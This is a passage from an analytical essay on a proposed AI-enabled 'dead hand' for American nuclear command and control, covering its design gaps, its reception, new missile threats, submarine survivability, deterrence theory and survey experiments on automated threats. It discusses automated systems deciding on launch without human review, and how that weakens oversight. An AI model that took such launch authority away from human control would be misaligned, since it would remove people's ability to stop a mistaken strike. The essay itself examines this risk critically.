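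To guard against mistakes, Lowther and McGiffin propose that wherever the system uses AI, several algorithms of different designs do the same job, and all of them must agree before the result goes forward. If they disagree, a person has to step in. Lowther and McGiffin compare this to the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which every slice has holes, but in different places, so no hole runs all the way through the stack. They also note that the United States has had about three dozen accidents with nuclear weapons since 1950 but no accidental nuclear explosion, and they credit redundant safety features for preventing one.

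The comparison holds only if the algorithms make different mistakes. A satellite and a radar measure different things, but three programs trained on the same infrared recordings could all misread the same unfamiliar event. In a real attack, an error by just one algorithm would also be enough to stop the process and send the question to a person.

### One attack in both modes

An invented example shows how much depends on the mode. Suppose a president has worked through 20 scenarios. In one, an adversary fires four missiles at a bomber base, and he chooses a strike of similar size on an enemy airfield. In another, 200 missiles head for the American silos, and he chooses a far larger response. Two years later, during a confrontation at sea, a submarine in the Atlantic fires ten missiles. Satellites detect the heat, and three algorithms all classify the events as ballistic missile launches.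 Tracking then shows the missiles heading for two bomber bases and the warning radar in Massachusetts. The first will land in about 12 minutes. None of the 20 scenarios matches this attack, but the four-missile attack is the closest.

In manual mode, officers convene a conference, and the president joins with perhaps seven minutes left. The system shows him the airfield strike he chose two years earlier. He can order it, pick another option from the black book or wait. An adviser may tell him that the adversary's government was offering a ceasefire an hour ago, or that the submarine's captain may have acted alone. The software saves some time and gives him a starting point, but it may also make the other options harder to consider, because his earlier choice lends authority to the one on the screen.

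Suppose that he switched the system to automatic the evening before and told the adversary. The algorithms' results agree, and the software finds the same match and authorises the strike on the airfield, possibly before anyone has reached him. Nobody asks whether ten missiles and a radar station are similar enough to four missiles and a bomber base. The ceasefire offer has no effect unless somebody included one in a scenario. If the order goes to land-based missiles, they could launch within minutes, and nobody can call them back.

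If one of the three algorithms had classed the launches as something else, a person would have had to step in. The president would then have been in roughly the same position as in manual mode, but with less time left.

### What the design leaves open

Lowther and McGiffin would have the president switch the system to automatic, but they do not say who may switch it back. A president who changed his mind after the missiles appeared might be able to stop the response, or might not have time. It is also unclear what happens if he turns on automatic mode and then loses contact. To work as a dead hand, the system would have to keep running. Any officer who suspected a false alarm would then need the authority to stop it, which Lowther and McGiffin do not mention.

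Lowther and McGiffin also set no minimum for how closely an attack must match a scenario. A rule that picks the closest scenario will always produce a response, even to an attack that barely resembles any of them. A designer might add a threshold and refer any attack below it to a person. That would help with unusual attacks, but an adversary who guessed the threshold could plan an attack to fall below it. They also do not explain how the system would identify who had fired, which matters when the missiles come from a submarine and several countries have submarines at sea.

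The largest gap is that the system might not retaliate if a surprise attack killed the president in peacetime, the situation that gives a dead hand its name. The system would presumably be in manual mode, in which it waits for a conference with the president, and Lowther and McGiffin write that in this mode "it does not function as a dead hand system". Leaving it on automatic every day would solve this, but the United States would then risk a mistaken launch all the time instead of only in a crisis. They do not say whether a vice president who took over would inherit the dead president's choices, or who would step in when the algorithms disagreed if everyone with authority to do so had been killed.

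Automatic mode could also launch weapons while the leaders were alive and reachable. The published design doesn't require a check on whether the president can still give orders, although Perimeter has a similar check in Yarynich's version. Lowther and McGiffin's description of Perimeter in War on the Rocks omits the bunker crew and the sensors that detect explosions, so in their account a lost connection appears to be enough to start a launch. If Yarynich is right, the Soviet system has more checks before a launch than the American design they describe.

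It is also unclear how the design would deal with the weapons that prompted it. The only detection task Lowther and McGiffin specify is recognising the heat of an intercontinental missile launch, which American satellites already do well. The low-flying cruise missiles that worried them in 2019 are hard to detect because sensors pick up so little, and faster software cannot make up for the missing data.

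### Whether AI would have authority to decide

In the same article, Lowther and McGiffin say their approach "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority". They also say they oppose general AI, meaning a system with broad abilities like a person's, and want only tools for narrow tasks. The claim about decision-making authority is correct for manual mode, since nothing happens until the president gives an order.

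Whether AI would decide anything in automatic mode depends on what counts as a decision. The president would already have chosen a response for each scenario and decided to turn the system on. An engineer could write the step that matches scenarios to responses as a fixed table, without machine learning, and in that narrow sense AI would decide nothing. But retaliation also requires someone to conclude that an attack is happening and what kind it is. Officers and the president now make those judgements. In automatic mode, algorithms would make them, and if the algorithms agreed, the system would authorise a nuclear strike without anyone reviewing the result. Lowther and McGiffin themselves wrote in 2019 that the system would "determine the response". The president would still control the policy, but the system would decide when it applied, which is the decision that matters in a false alarm.

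Lowther and McGiffin were less confident that a president would go along with it. They admitted that getting a president to choose responses in advance might seem implausible under present conditions, but argued that nobody can know because nobody has tried. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* takes the opposite view, arguing that if leaders would refuse to hand any power to a computer, it would presumably be this one. It acknowledges that Perimeter is a counterexample.

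### Reception and later advocacy

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was the most senior official known to have answered the 2019 article, and he dismissed it. He told a conference that September that he had read it and that his immediate answer was "No. We do not", according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). He described himself as the department's strongest proponent of AI, but said nuclear command was the one area where he paused. His center had no part in modernising NC3. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, written after he retired, still held that only human leaders should make launch decisions.

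Outside the government, the political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field that people tend to trust automated warnings too readily, and that designers would have to train the software on simulated attacks. He doubted that the United States would build such a system anyway, because it was confident that its forces could retaliate after a first strike. CSIS, a Washington think tank, published a reply that said Lowther and McGiffin might be right about the problem but rejected their solution. Much of the reaction was less careful, and one contributor to War on the Rocks complained of "Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets".

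Lowther replied that critics expected AI to be perfect while excusing people who make mistakes under stress. He wrote that the United States had avoided nuclear disaster through layers of safeguards and that an AI system would need the same. He may have had Shanahan in mind when he predicted that competition with Russia and China could force the country to adopt technologies that its current leaders ruled out.

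Both men are now vice presidents of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, Lowther for research and McGiffin for education. In NucleCast's *Enhancing Decision-Making*, an episode of the podcast that Lowther hosts, they argued again for an AI-enabled NC3 system with a dead hand and discussed its strengths and weaknesses. Their colleague Peter Huessy puts less weight on speed. He said in November 2025 that "rapidly collecting bad information doesn't make it good", though he was talking about warning data in general and did not reject the dead hand by name. Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* quotes him in an argument for keeping humans in charge of launch decisions.

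Few others have argued publicly for an American dead hand. When Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz wrote about automated nuclear threats for War on the Rocks in August 2026, they still cited Lowther and McGiffin for the case in favor. The political scientist Nathan Orlando responded in the journal Survival to "some experts" who want an AI-based version, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language news report. He said the idea's main attraction was certainty, since the strikes would go ahead even if part of the command system had failed, but argued that human judgement had repeatedly prevented disaster. Some people who want more AI in nuclear matters propose more limited uses. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, for instance, recommends that planners use it to study how an adversary might react to different courses of action.

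No American official or programme is publicly known to have taken up the proposal. The Air Force's Air University republished the 2019 article on its website, but the article carried a disclaimer that the views were the authors' own. In 2024 Tarun Chhabra, then director of technology at the National Security Council, said that autonomous systems should not get near a decision to launch, and called this long-standing American policy. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that Congress has since taken a similar position, as did Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in a 2024 understanding. A classified study could exist, but it would contradict what officials have said in public.

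Contractors are hiring AI specialists to work with Strategic Command. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) found advertisements for engineers to simplify command and control and to model nuclear planning. None of the advertisements it describes involves automated launch. The article's greater concern is "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or conventional strikes to stop missiles before they fly. The general in charge of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, has said that such operations will be a core part of it. They resemble the preemption that Lowther and McGiffin considered in 2019, but that was a nuclear first strike.

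## Whether new weapons leave a president too little time

Lowther and McGiffin's case for automation depends on what they call attack-time compression, the shrinking time in which leaders can detect an attack, decide and give orders. The weapons they name cause different problems, though they treat the compression as a single trend. Some weapons might arrive sooner, while others might go undetected for longer or leave officers unable to tell the president what would be hit. The table compares each threat with an ordinary ballistic missile fired from the same distance.

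| Threat | Shorter flight? | Later detection? | Hidden target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic glide vehicle | By a few minutes at some ranges | By radar, not by satellite | Yes, for much of the flight |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | No, about the same | Possibly, because its booster is small | Yes, it can turn |
| Stealthy cruise missile | No, much longer | Yes, perhaps until impact | Yes |
| Poseidon nuclear torpedo | No, far longer | Yes | Yes, but only among coastal targets |
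| Submarine missile on a flattened path | Yes, by up to about half | No | No |
| Attack on satellites and communications | No | Yes | Yes, if tracking data are lost |

### Hypersonic gliders

A large rocket launches a hypersonic glide vehicle much as it would launch a warhead, but the vehicle re-enters the atmosphere early and glides the rest of the way without power. Lowther and McGiffin's example was Russia's Avangard. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated such a flight with data from the HTV-2, an experimental American glider. In their model, the vehicle begins to glide 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at a speed of 6.1 km per second.

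A ballistic warhead spends most of its flight above the atmosphere, while a glider relies on air for lift and is slowed by drag. In steady flight, a glider loses speed at a rate of roughly (g − v²/r) ÷ (L/D), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, v the glider's speed, r its distance from the centre of the Earth and L/D its ratio of lift to drag, which Tracy and Wright put at 2.6. The deceleration increases as the glider slows, from about 1.5 metres per second every second at 6.1 km per second to about 3.2 at 3 km per second.

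For a target 10,000 km away, the glider has 6,900 km left to glide. The formula gives about 26 minutes for that stretch and 36 minutes for the whole flight, compared with about 33 for a ballistic missile on the usual high arc. At 8,100 km the glider is faster, taking roughly 26 minutes to the ballistic missile's 30. But Tracy and Wright found that the same rocket could deliver a ballistic warhead over that distance in some 22 minutes by using a flatter path, called a depressed trajectory. Avangard may be faster than the HTV-2. If it began gliding at 7 km per second from the same point, it would cover 10,000 km in about 28 minutes.

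O'Brien argued in 2019 that gliders are slower than ordinary missiles over long distances and so give leaders more time. In this model, that is true of the longest flights but not of all intercontinental ones. Either way, the glider changes a half-hour flight by only a few minutes.

Satellites can detect gliders. The launch rocket is as bright as any other of its size, and friction heats the glider to well over 1,000 degrees. Tracy and Wright calculated that America's older warning satellites could follow a typical glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and that a sensor like those on the newer satellites could follow it almost to the end. The newer sensors' performance is secret, so the second result relies on a 2004 estimate by the American Physical Society.

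Gliders are harder to detect with ground radar, which cannot see past the horizon and would pick up a low-flying glider only within a few hundred kilometres. Near the end of a 10,000 km flight, a glider covers 400 km in about three minutes. Dual phenomenology requires a second confirmation from a different kind of sensor. For a ballistic missile, radar can provide this about ten minutes after launch, leaving 20 minutes or more before impact. If a glider avoided the northern radars, radar confirmation might come three minutes before impact. Satellites could keep observing the glider, but a second infrared observation would not meet the requirement. Tracy and Wright concluded that gliders are unlikely to reduce response time meaningfully. They are right about flight time, but a president who insisted on radar confirmation before launching would lose most of the time he now has.

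Lowther and McGiffin also wrote that a glider can hide its target until the last few seconds. A Breaking Defense article (2021) about Tracy and Wright's work agreed that manoeuvring makes gliders harder to track than ballistic missiles. Early in its glide, the vehicle can turn towards places thousands of kilometres apart. But turning slows it, and in the model, by the time the glider is too cool for the newer satellites to detect, it can reach only an area about the size of Pennsylvania. O'Brien pointed out that the president would probably know how many gliders were coming even if he did not know where each would land.

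### Missiles that arrive in minutes

The six-minute figure in the 2019 article was for a hypersonic cruise missile, which is powered by an engine and stays in the atmosphere throughout its flight. At Mach 5, or about 1.5 km per second, it covers 540 km in six minutes. Russia's Zircon reportedly has a range of about 400 km at Mach 5 to 6, according to Wright and Tracy (2024), in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, and would cover that distance in about four and a half minutes at Mach 5. China says it tested a missile in 2018 that reportedly has a range of 700 to 800 km. The type of jet fuel these missiles burn gives too little thrust above Mach 7 or 8 for them to match the speed of a long-range glider.

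A ship or submarine would therefore have to carry the missile close to its target. Washington is less than 200 km from the open Atlantic, so a Zircon could reach it from about 200 km offshore. Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska and the missile fields of the northern plains are well out of range. The Pentagon official Michael White warned in 2021 of weapons that "dramatically compress the timelines", but he was describing a "tactical battlefield". Slofer's *Progress in Hypersonics Missiles and Space Defense* quotes him in a discussion of attacks on ships.

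The Zircon still makes a cruise missile attack on Washington from a submarine faster. Attack submarines have long carried subsonic cruise missiles, which need almost half an hour to fly 400 km. A submarine armed with Zircons could hit the White House before the president had finished hearing the warning. This endangers the leadership, but it does not require the United States to fire its silo-based missiles within six minutes, because the Zircon cannot reach their silos.

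Ballistic missiles from submarines could already arrive almost as quickly. A missile fired from 2,000 km away, a range that would reach bomber bases and command centres well inland, takes about 13 minutes on the usual arc. On a flatter path that peaks at around 100 km, it would take seven or eight minutes by a simple calculation. Satellites would see the launch at once, but people would have very little time to act on the warning. Of the weapons Lowther and McGiffin worry about, a submarine missile on this flatter path most clearly shortens the flight, and it needs no new technology. Soviet submarines patrolled within missile range of the American coast during the Cold War.

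### Weapons that sensors may miss

Stealthy cruise missiles are slow but hard to detect. At 900 km per hour, one takes more than two hours to fly 2,000 km, but it stays low, follows the terrain and reflects little radar energy. Satellites also have trouble detecting its small rocket booster. Lowther and McGiffin added that a Russian firm had marketed a launcher that looks like a shipping container, which a merchant ship could bring close to shore.

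O'Brien accepted that cruise missiles are a real problem, but said the problem had existed for decades. Washington has interceptors around it for that reason, and the Army once tried to watch for cruise missiles with JLENS, a radar programme that failed. He did not think the threat had grown since the Cold War, when dozens of Soviet attack submarines might have fired at the capital. This answers the claim that the danger is new, but the gap in radar coverage remains, and automation cannot close it.

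Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range, is slower still. Even at 100 knots, it would take more than a day to travel 5,000 km. O'Brien noted that it could hit ports and coastal cities but not inland targets such as those in Nebraska, and that it would probably not get close enough to Washington to threaten the leadership. It could destroy a submarine base, but not the submarines already at sea. He added that Vladimir Putin had spoken openly of weapons like these as a way to get past American missile defences, which does not require surprising the president.

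### Attacks on satellites and communications

The largest loss of warning time could come from an attack on the sensors. If an enemy blinded the warning satellites, ground radars would give the first warning of a missile from Russia about ten minutes after launch, and the United States would lose about a third of its warning time. Hays reports that China is deploying a range of weapons that threaten the satellites NC3 uses, and that Russia is fielding its own and may be planning to put a nuclear weapon in low orbit. America's main missile-warning satellites orbit far higher. An attack on them would itself be a warning, although in a conventional war the two sides might attack satellites for other reasons.

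Cyberattacks could have similar effects. In *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023), Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues describe two ways to feed false data to a warning system. A nuclear power planning a first strike would want to hide real missiles, while a terrorist group might fake a missile attack to provoke a war. They also worry about malicious code that reaches NC3 through its suppliers. Hays thinks the Pentagon is creating more openings for such attacks by replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems.

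These threats are stronger evidence than the new missiles for Lowther and McGiffin's claim that NC3 is in danger. But automation would not avoid them, because software that decides on retaliation needs the same satellites to detect the attack and the same links to send the order.

### Losing the silos and losing the power to retaliate

Lowther and McGiffin's argument combines two dangers. An attack might destroy the silo-based missiles before the president fires them, or it might leave nobody able to order retaliation. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also treat destroying a rival's arsenal and disabling its command system as separate ways to prevent a second strike.

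The present timetable dates from 1979, when, according to Falcone and colleagues, the United States adopted a launch-under-attack posture because officials thought that thousands of Soviet warheads could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos. Planners allowed five minutes for the launch sequence, which left about 25 for detection, assessment and the president's decision. That reasoning has since weakened. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at MIT in which hundreds of the silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike. Another analysis they cite found that the United States would have more warheads for each target after a Russian attack than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty and no longer worth hitting. These results depend on assumptions about how many warheads an enemy uses and how accurate they are, and a joint Russian and Chinese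 attack could destroy more of the missiles.

Submarines make the silos even less important. In his reply, O'Brien argued mainly that Russia's new weapons had not changed the strategic balance, that software would cope badly with ambiguous or missing data, and that people must make such decisions. But he also noted briefly that some ballistic missile submarines are always at sea. An attack on land targets therefore cannot disarm the United States, and the president does not have to give an order before the first missile lands.

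Lowther feared that communications would fail, and cited a study by David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, and two co-authors. They had found that NC3 suffered from "benign neglect" and that deterrence could not be guaranteed without large-scale modernisation. The risk of failed communications is a better argument than the speed of new missiles, because a submarine whose captain receives no order may never fire. But the study, as Lowther reports it, recommends better communications, not automated decisions.

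Automation would also solve less of this problem than Lowther suggests. If both the peacetime network and the backup links have failed, neither a general nor a computer in Nebraska can reach a submarine. Automation would help only if it sent the order before the links failed, or if the links survived and every person with authority was dead or unreachable. Sending the order early would mean acting on warning alone, and if the links survived, a living successor could use them too.

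Lowther and McGiffin did not distinguish between the two dangers in 2024 either. They wrote in War on the Rocks that Perimeter had let Soviet leaders consider riding out an attack, and that an American dead hand would serve a similar purpose. But their automatic mode responds to incoming weapons, so it protects the silos by firing early and gives up the chance to ride out the attack.

### Whether submarines will stay hidden

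If an enemy could find the submarines, the case for waiting would be much weaker. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate them reliably could reduce a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Some analysts predict that sensors and software will make the oceans "transparent", much as radar did for the sky.

The most detailed recent assessments disagree. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only using AI to process passive sonar, which listens for the sounds a submarine makes, would improve detection. He called that gain evolutionary and thought a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

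Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reached a similar conclusion from the geography. American missile submarines patrol alone across tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. An enemy would have to search that area, pick out faint sounds from a noisy sea, and keep track of each submarine through decoys and jamming. Better software cannot recover a signal that the noise has buried. Nuclear submarines already have so much trouble detecting one another that they occasionally collide. The range at which passive sonar works seems to be shrinking as submarines get quieter, so active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, has become more important. Stefanick also expects new sensors to help the defender more, since a country can install them more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean. He thinks submarines at sea will remain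 reliable for at least 20 years, but those in port are more exposed because satellites can see them.

China is investing heavily in making submarines easier to detect. In testimony to a congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) described its naval build-up as perhaps the most consequential expansion of undersea power since the Cold War, intended to undermine American superiority. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a planned five-layer network and an August 2025 exercise in which Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time. Asia Times reports one researcher's forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, and claims in Chinese articles that a layered system could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5%. Two specialists at the Royal United Services Institute in London replied that this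 would take many connected sensors and, presumably, a great deal of data on the sounds each submarine makes. The Guardian notes that much of what is said about new detection methods is speculative and that most of it comes from China.

Even if each American submarine had only a 5% chance of surviving a first strike, an attacker would risk retaliation. If eight were at sea and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, and one submarine can destroy dozens of targets. A single breakthrough in detection might expose all eight together, which would lower the odds of a survivor. But the attacker would have to trust the breakthrough without a full test. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* points out that nobody can rehearse a real first strike.

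The evidence therefore suggests that the submarines can stay hidden for now. A secret advance in detection is possible, but it would probably show up first in seas close to China, where sensors are easiest to lay and American missile submarines have little need to go.

### Alternatives to automation

The United States can already ride out an attack and then retaliate, but only if an authorised person survives to give the order. In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin considered mobile missiles, which would make the land-based force harder to destroy and reduce the pressure to fire it quickly. Mobile missiles would not help if the president were dead or cut off.

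Other measures deal with that second danger. O'Brien recommended mobile command posts, duplicate communications and keeping potential successors in different places, as the government did during the Cold War. He also wanted the next Air Force One to be able to refuel in the air, a capability earlier plans had dropped, so that a president could fly for hours longer while deciding. None of this would help a president killed in the first four minutes, but a successor elsewhere would have a better chance of taking over. Hays finds that responsibility for modernising NC3 is split among too many organisations, which makes even this conventional work harder to complete.

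O'Brien also suggested British-style letters of last resort. These would let a president decide in advance, without the haste of an automatic system. But the United States would have to accept the risks of pre-delegation, because submarine captains could fire without a new order from the president.

Better warning before an attack would help with both dangers, because submarines could leave port, bombers could disperse and successors could move. The hard part is often connecting facts that intelligence agencies already have. In 1962, American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. According to O'Brien, analysts did not connect the evidence until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. He favoured using AI to make such connections and leaving launch decisions to people.

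Falcone and colleagues propose a change in procedure they call "decide under attack", which James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, had suggested earlier. On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike instead of an immediate one. He might ready the submarines and land-based missiles but keep the bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side. If the warning proved false, he would cancel the strike. If it was real and he was killed or lost contact, the forces would still have his order.

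Like a dead hand, this plan allows retaliation after the president's death, but the president gives the order himself, during the crisis and with a particular attack in view. In the worst case, a false alarm is followed by a real breakdown in communications, and he cannot cancel the order. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might try to cause this by faking an attack on several systems and then cutting the links. They expect the delay and the remaining links to prevent a mistaken launch, because most communications would still work if there were no real attack. The risk depends heavily on whether crews would have to wait for proof that weapons had landed, which they mention as a reason to delay but do not make a firm condition. In 2024 Lowther and McGiffin cited Falcone and colleagues' article on the difficulties of bringing AI into NC3 but did not discuss this alternative.

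A country with fewer of these options might have a better reason to automate. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a March 2026 interview with Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, presents the view that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. The two countries' forces fit that view. Russia may have only one working early-warning satellite, so its leaders could learn of an attack late or not at all. Stefanick writes that its submarines are easier to detect than American ones and stay in protected waters near home, where American attack submarines can look for them. American commanders have better warning and submarines that no one is known to be able to find, so they risk less by waiting for a person to decide.

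## Whether an automatic response would deter attack or make war likelier

An adversary that cannot find American submarines has good reason to expect retaliation. It might still attack if it believed it could kill or cut off everyone with the authority to order that retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin want a dead hand to remove this temptation. Their argument needs four premises:

1. An adversary might hope to prevent retaliation by attacking American leaders or their communications.
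2. An automatic response would take away that hope.
3. The adversary would know about the automatic response and believe that it would work.
4. The attacks it prevented would matter more than the wars it might cause.

Some opponents of automation accept the second premise. Gordon Chang argues for human control of launch decisions in his essay for the Pacific Research Institute, but he writes that a decapitation strike on China would no longer make sense if China automated its response, because killing its leaders would trigger a nuclear strike. The same reasoning applies to the United States if enough communications survive to carry the order.

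### When a greater chance of retaliation matters

A simple calculation shows when the first two premises matter. Let B be what an adversary expects to gain by attacking and L what it would lose if American weapons hit it. Let r be the chance of retaliation if it attacks, and w the chance that American weapons will hit it even if it waits. Attacking is worth B − rL and waiting is worth −wL, so the adversary does better to wait when (r − w)L > B.

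Suppose that B is 5% of L. In calm times, the adversary might put r at 90% and w near zero, so attacking would make no sense, and raising r to 99% would not change its decision. In a severe crisis, it might think a decapitation strike would probably work, which lowers r to 20%, and fear an American first strike, which raises w to 16%. The difference between r and w is then 4%, and attacking looks slightly better than waiting. An automatic response that the adversary believed in could raise r back to 90% and make waiting the better choice again.

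A dead hand would therefore help most against a government that is frightened and confident that it could decapitate the United States. Because American submarines are hard to find, r should not fall anywhere near 20%, but a badly informed government might think it had. Automation could also make matters worse. Any chance that the system might fire by mistake raises w. If the adversary doubts that the system works but takes its activation as a sign that the United States is about to attack, w goes up while r stays low.

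### Commitment and chance

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described a hypothetical "doomsday machine" in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. A computer connected to sensors would set off bombs and kill everyone on Earth if a Soviet attack passed a set limit. Kahn thought it would deter very well, but he rejected it because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and give nobody a chance to intervene. Lowther and McGiffin's system would do far less damage, since it could choose only among strikes that a president had approved, but Kahn's objection about intervention also applies to its automatic mode.

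The economist Thomas Schelling explained why giving up control can be an advantage, and *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) builds on two of his ideas. The first is commitment. In a game where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. The second is the "threat that leaves something to chance". A climber roped to a companion cannot credibly threaten to jump, because he would die too. But he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and his companion may give in to end the danger.

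Leaders can also limit their own freedom by delegating launch authority to officers, putting forces on high alert or making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. In each case, somebody still has to decide to fire, and might refuse. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation goes further, because the harm a nuclear war would cause has no effect on a computer's response unless programmers include it.

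According to Lowther and McGiffin's War on the Rocks article, early B-52 bombers carried a similar device, a dead man's switch that would detonate the bombs if enemy defences incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. The crew would presumably have armed it only on a wartime mission, after a president had decided to attack, whereas an American dead hand would have to determine whether there was a war.

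Automatic mode combines a commitment to answer an attack with the risk of a mistaken launch. That risk gives both sides a reason to end the crisis, but it also threatens an adversary that is behaving well. Even after the adversary backs down, a false alarm can cause a launch until someone returns the system to manual.

Another War on the Rocks article discusses this trade-off in terms of positive control, which lets the proper authority release the weapons, and negative control, which prevents any other use. Automation would strengthen positive control if the leaders were dead, but it would weaken negative control whenever the system was on.

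### Whether an adversary would believe it

Showing an adversary that a computer controls missiles is much harder than letting the other driver in a game of chicken see the steering wheel fly out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that governments are unlikely to share the program's source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats are useful, governments also have a reason to claim that they have such a system when they don't.

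Some governments could make the claim more convincingly than others. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that an adversary might believe an autocrat who is known to distrust his generals, or a leader who is losing a war and needs to gamble. A leader who publicly announced that the system was on would stake their reputation on the claim. Foreign intelligence agencies could also seek confirmation from agents and intercepted messages.

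The United States would find it harder than most countries to make an automatic threat believable, because its officials have said repeatedly that people will make launch decisions. An adversary might also share New Paradigms Forum's doubt that leaders would hand such power to a computer, and so not believe an American announcement. Lowther and McGiffin's design includes a switch between automatic and manual modes, so a president could announce automatic mode but secretly leave the system on manual. In *Dr. Strangelove*, nobody can turn the doomsday machine off, and its defender calls that essential. Giving up the switch could make a president's threat more believable, but the president could not then stop the system after a false alarm.

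Nathan Orlando's article "Salvific User Error", in the April-May 2026 issue of Survival, argues that the mere suspicion of an automatic response, without conscience or hesitation, might be enough to deter an attacker. Orlando calls this a modified "madman theory", after the idea that a leader gains by seeming irrational enough to carry out a ruinous threat. According to RTVI, he also thinks that rival nuclear powers may eventually let AI make launch decisions, because nobody can guarantee that they would all obey a ban.

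He still concludes that automated launch decisions would make nuclear powers no safer and expose everyone to catastrophic risk. The two claims are compatible, because if suspicion alone deters, a country can have much of the benefit without building anything. Most of his article defends human hesitation. Drawing on Schelling and on Bernard Brodie, an early nuclear strategist, he holds that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reconsider, all of which people supply. Some of his evidence about AI is weaker. He cites the inability of GPT-4, a model from 2023, to explain its reasoning, which has little bearing on newer models and none on a system of fixed rules. His main argument doesn't depend on this evidence, because even a system whose reasoning could be fully explained would remove human hesitation.

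### Testing automated threats in Britain

No country has openly used an automated launch system to threaten another, so Schwartz and Horowitz studied the question with preregistered survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and the war in Ukraine ended in 2025 with Russia holding much of the country's east.

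Every participant first read an ambiguous threat: Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia but did not mention a nuclear response. Participants then read versions in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In the non-automated version, Putin would still decide whether to launch. In the automated version, Russian AI would launch the weapon if warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

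After each version, participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said whether Britain should join NATO in crossing it, which measured the threat's effectiveness. Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times:

- **September 2023.** They recruited 800 members of the public, and about half read each explicit threat.
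- **February 2024.** They recruited about 1,060 more and removed the sentences saying that Putin or a computer would make the final decision. A real system might include an override, so this was a harder test.
- **October 2024.** They surveyed 117 members of parliament with the February wording. Each read both explicit threats, in random order.

Explicit threats worked better than ambiguous ones in all three samples. In the first, 35% of participants thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after the ambiguous threat, compared with 56% after an explicit one. Support for crossing Putin's line fell from 54% to 45%. The added effect of automation was less consistent:

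| Sample | Credibility of automated threat, compared with explicit human-controlled threat | Effectiveness | Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant | Higher |
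| 117 members of parliament | 0.6 points higher, not significant | 0.18 points higher on a seven-point scale | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

Their 2026 article reports a credibility difference of more than 13 points in a sample of over 1,000 citizens, probably from the second experiment. In the first experiment, automation did not make people significantly more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending or more opposed to nuclear disarmament than an explicit threat under human control did. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of Russia was already too high to rise much.

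The politicians' answers are the most relevant and the most puzzling. On average they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% under either explicit threat, yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. The politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system that nobody can bargain with, which made them more anxious to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for backing down to a machine.

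The result is also statistically fragile, with a sample of 117 politicians. The difference on the seven-point scale has a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that if automation had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. Schwartz and Horowitz appear to have tested only for differences in the direction they predicted. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the p-value to about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

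The experiment also gives only limited support to the case for an American dead hand. Participants read in the scenario that the system existed and was switched on, so they didn't have to judge whether that was true. They were also responding to a threat to use nuclear weapons first, in support of an invasion. Such a threat is hard to believe when a human makes it, so automation could add credibility. It could add less to a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States, which is already much easier to believe. Finally, the participants were British parliamentarians, while Lowther and McGiffin want to deter people in Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang.

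### Automation as a tool of coercion

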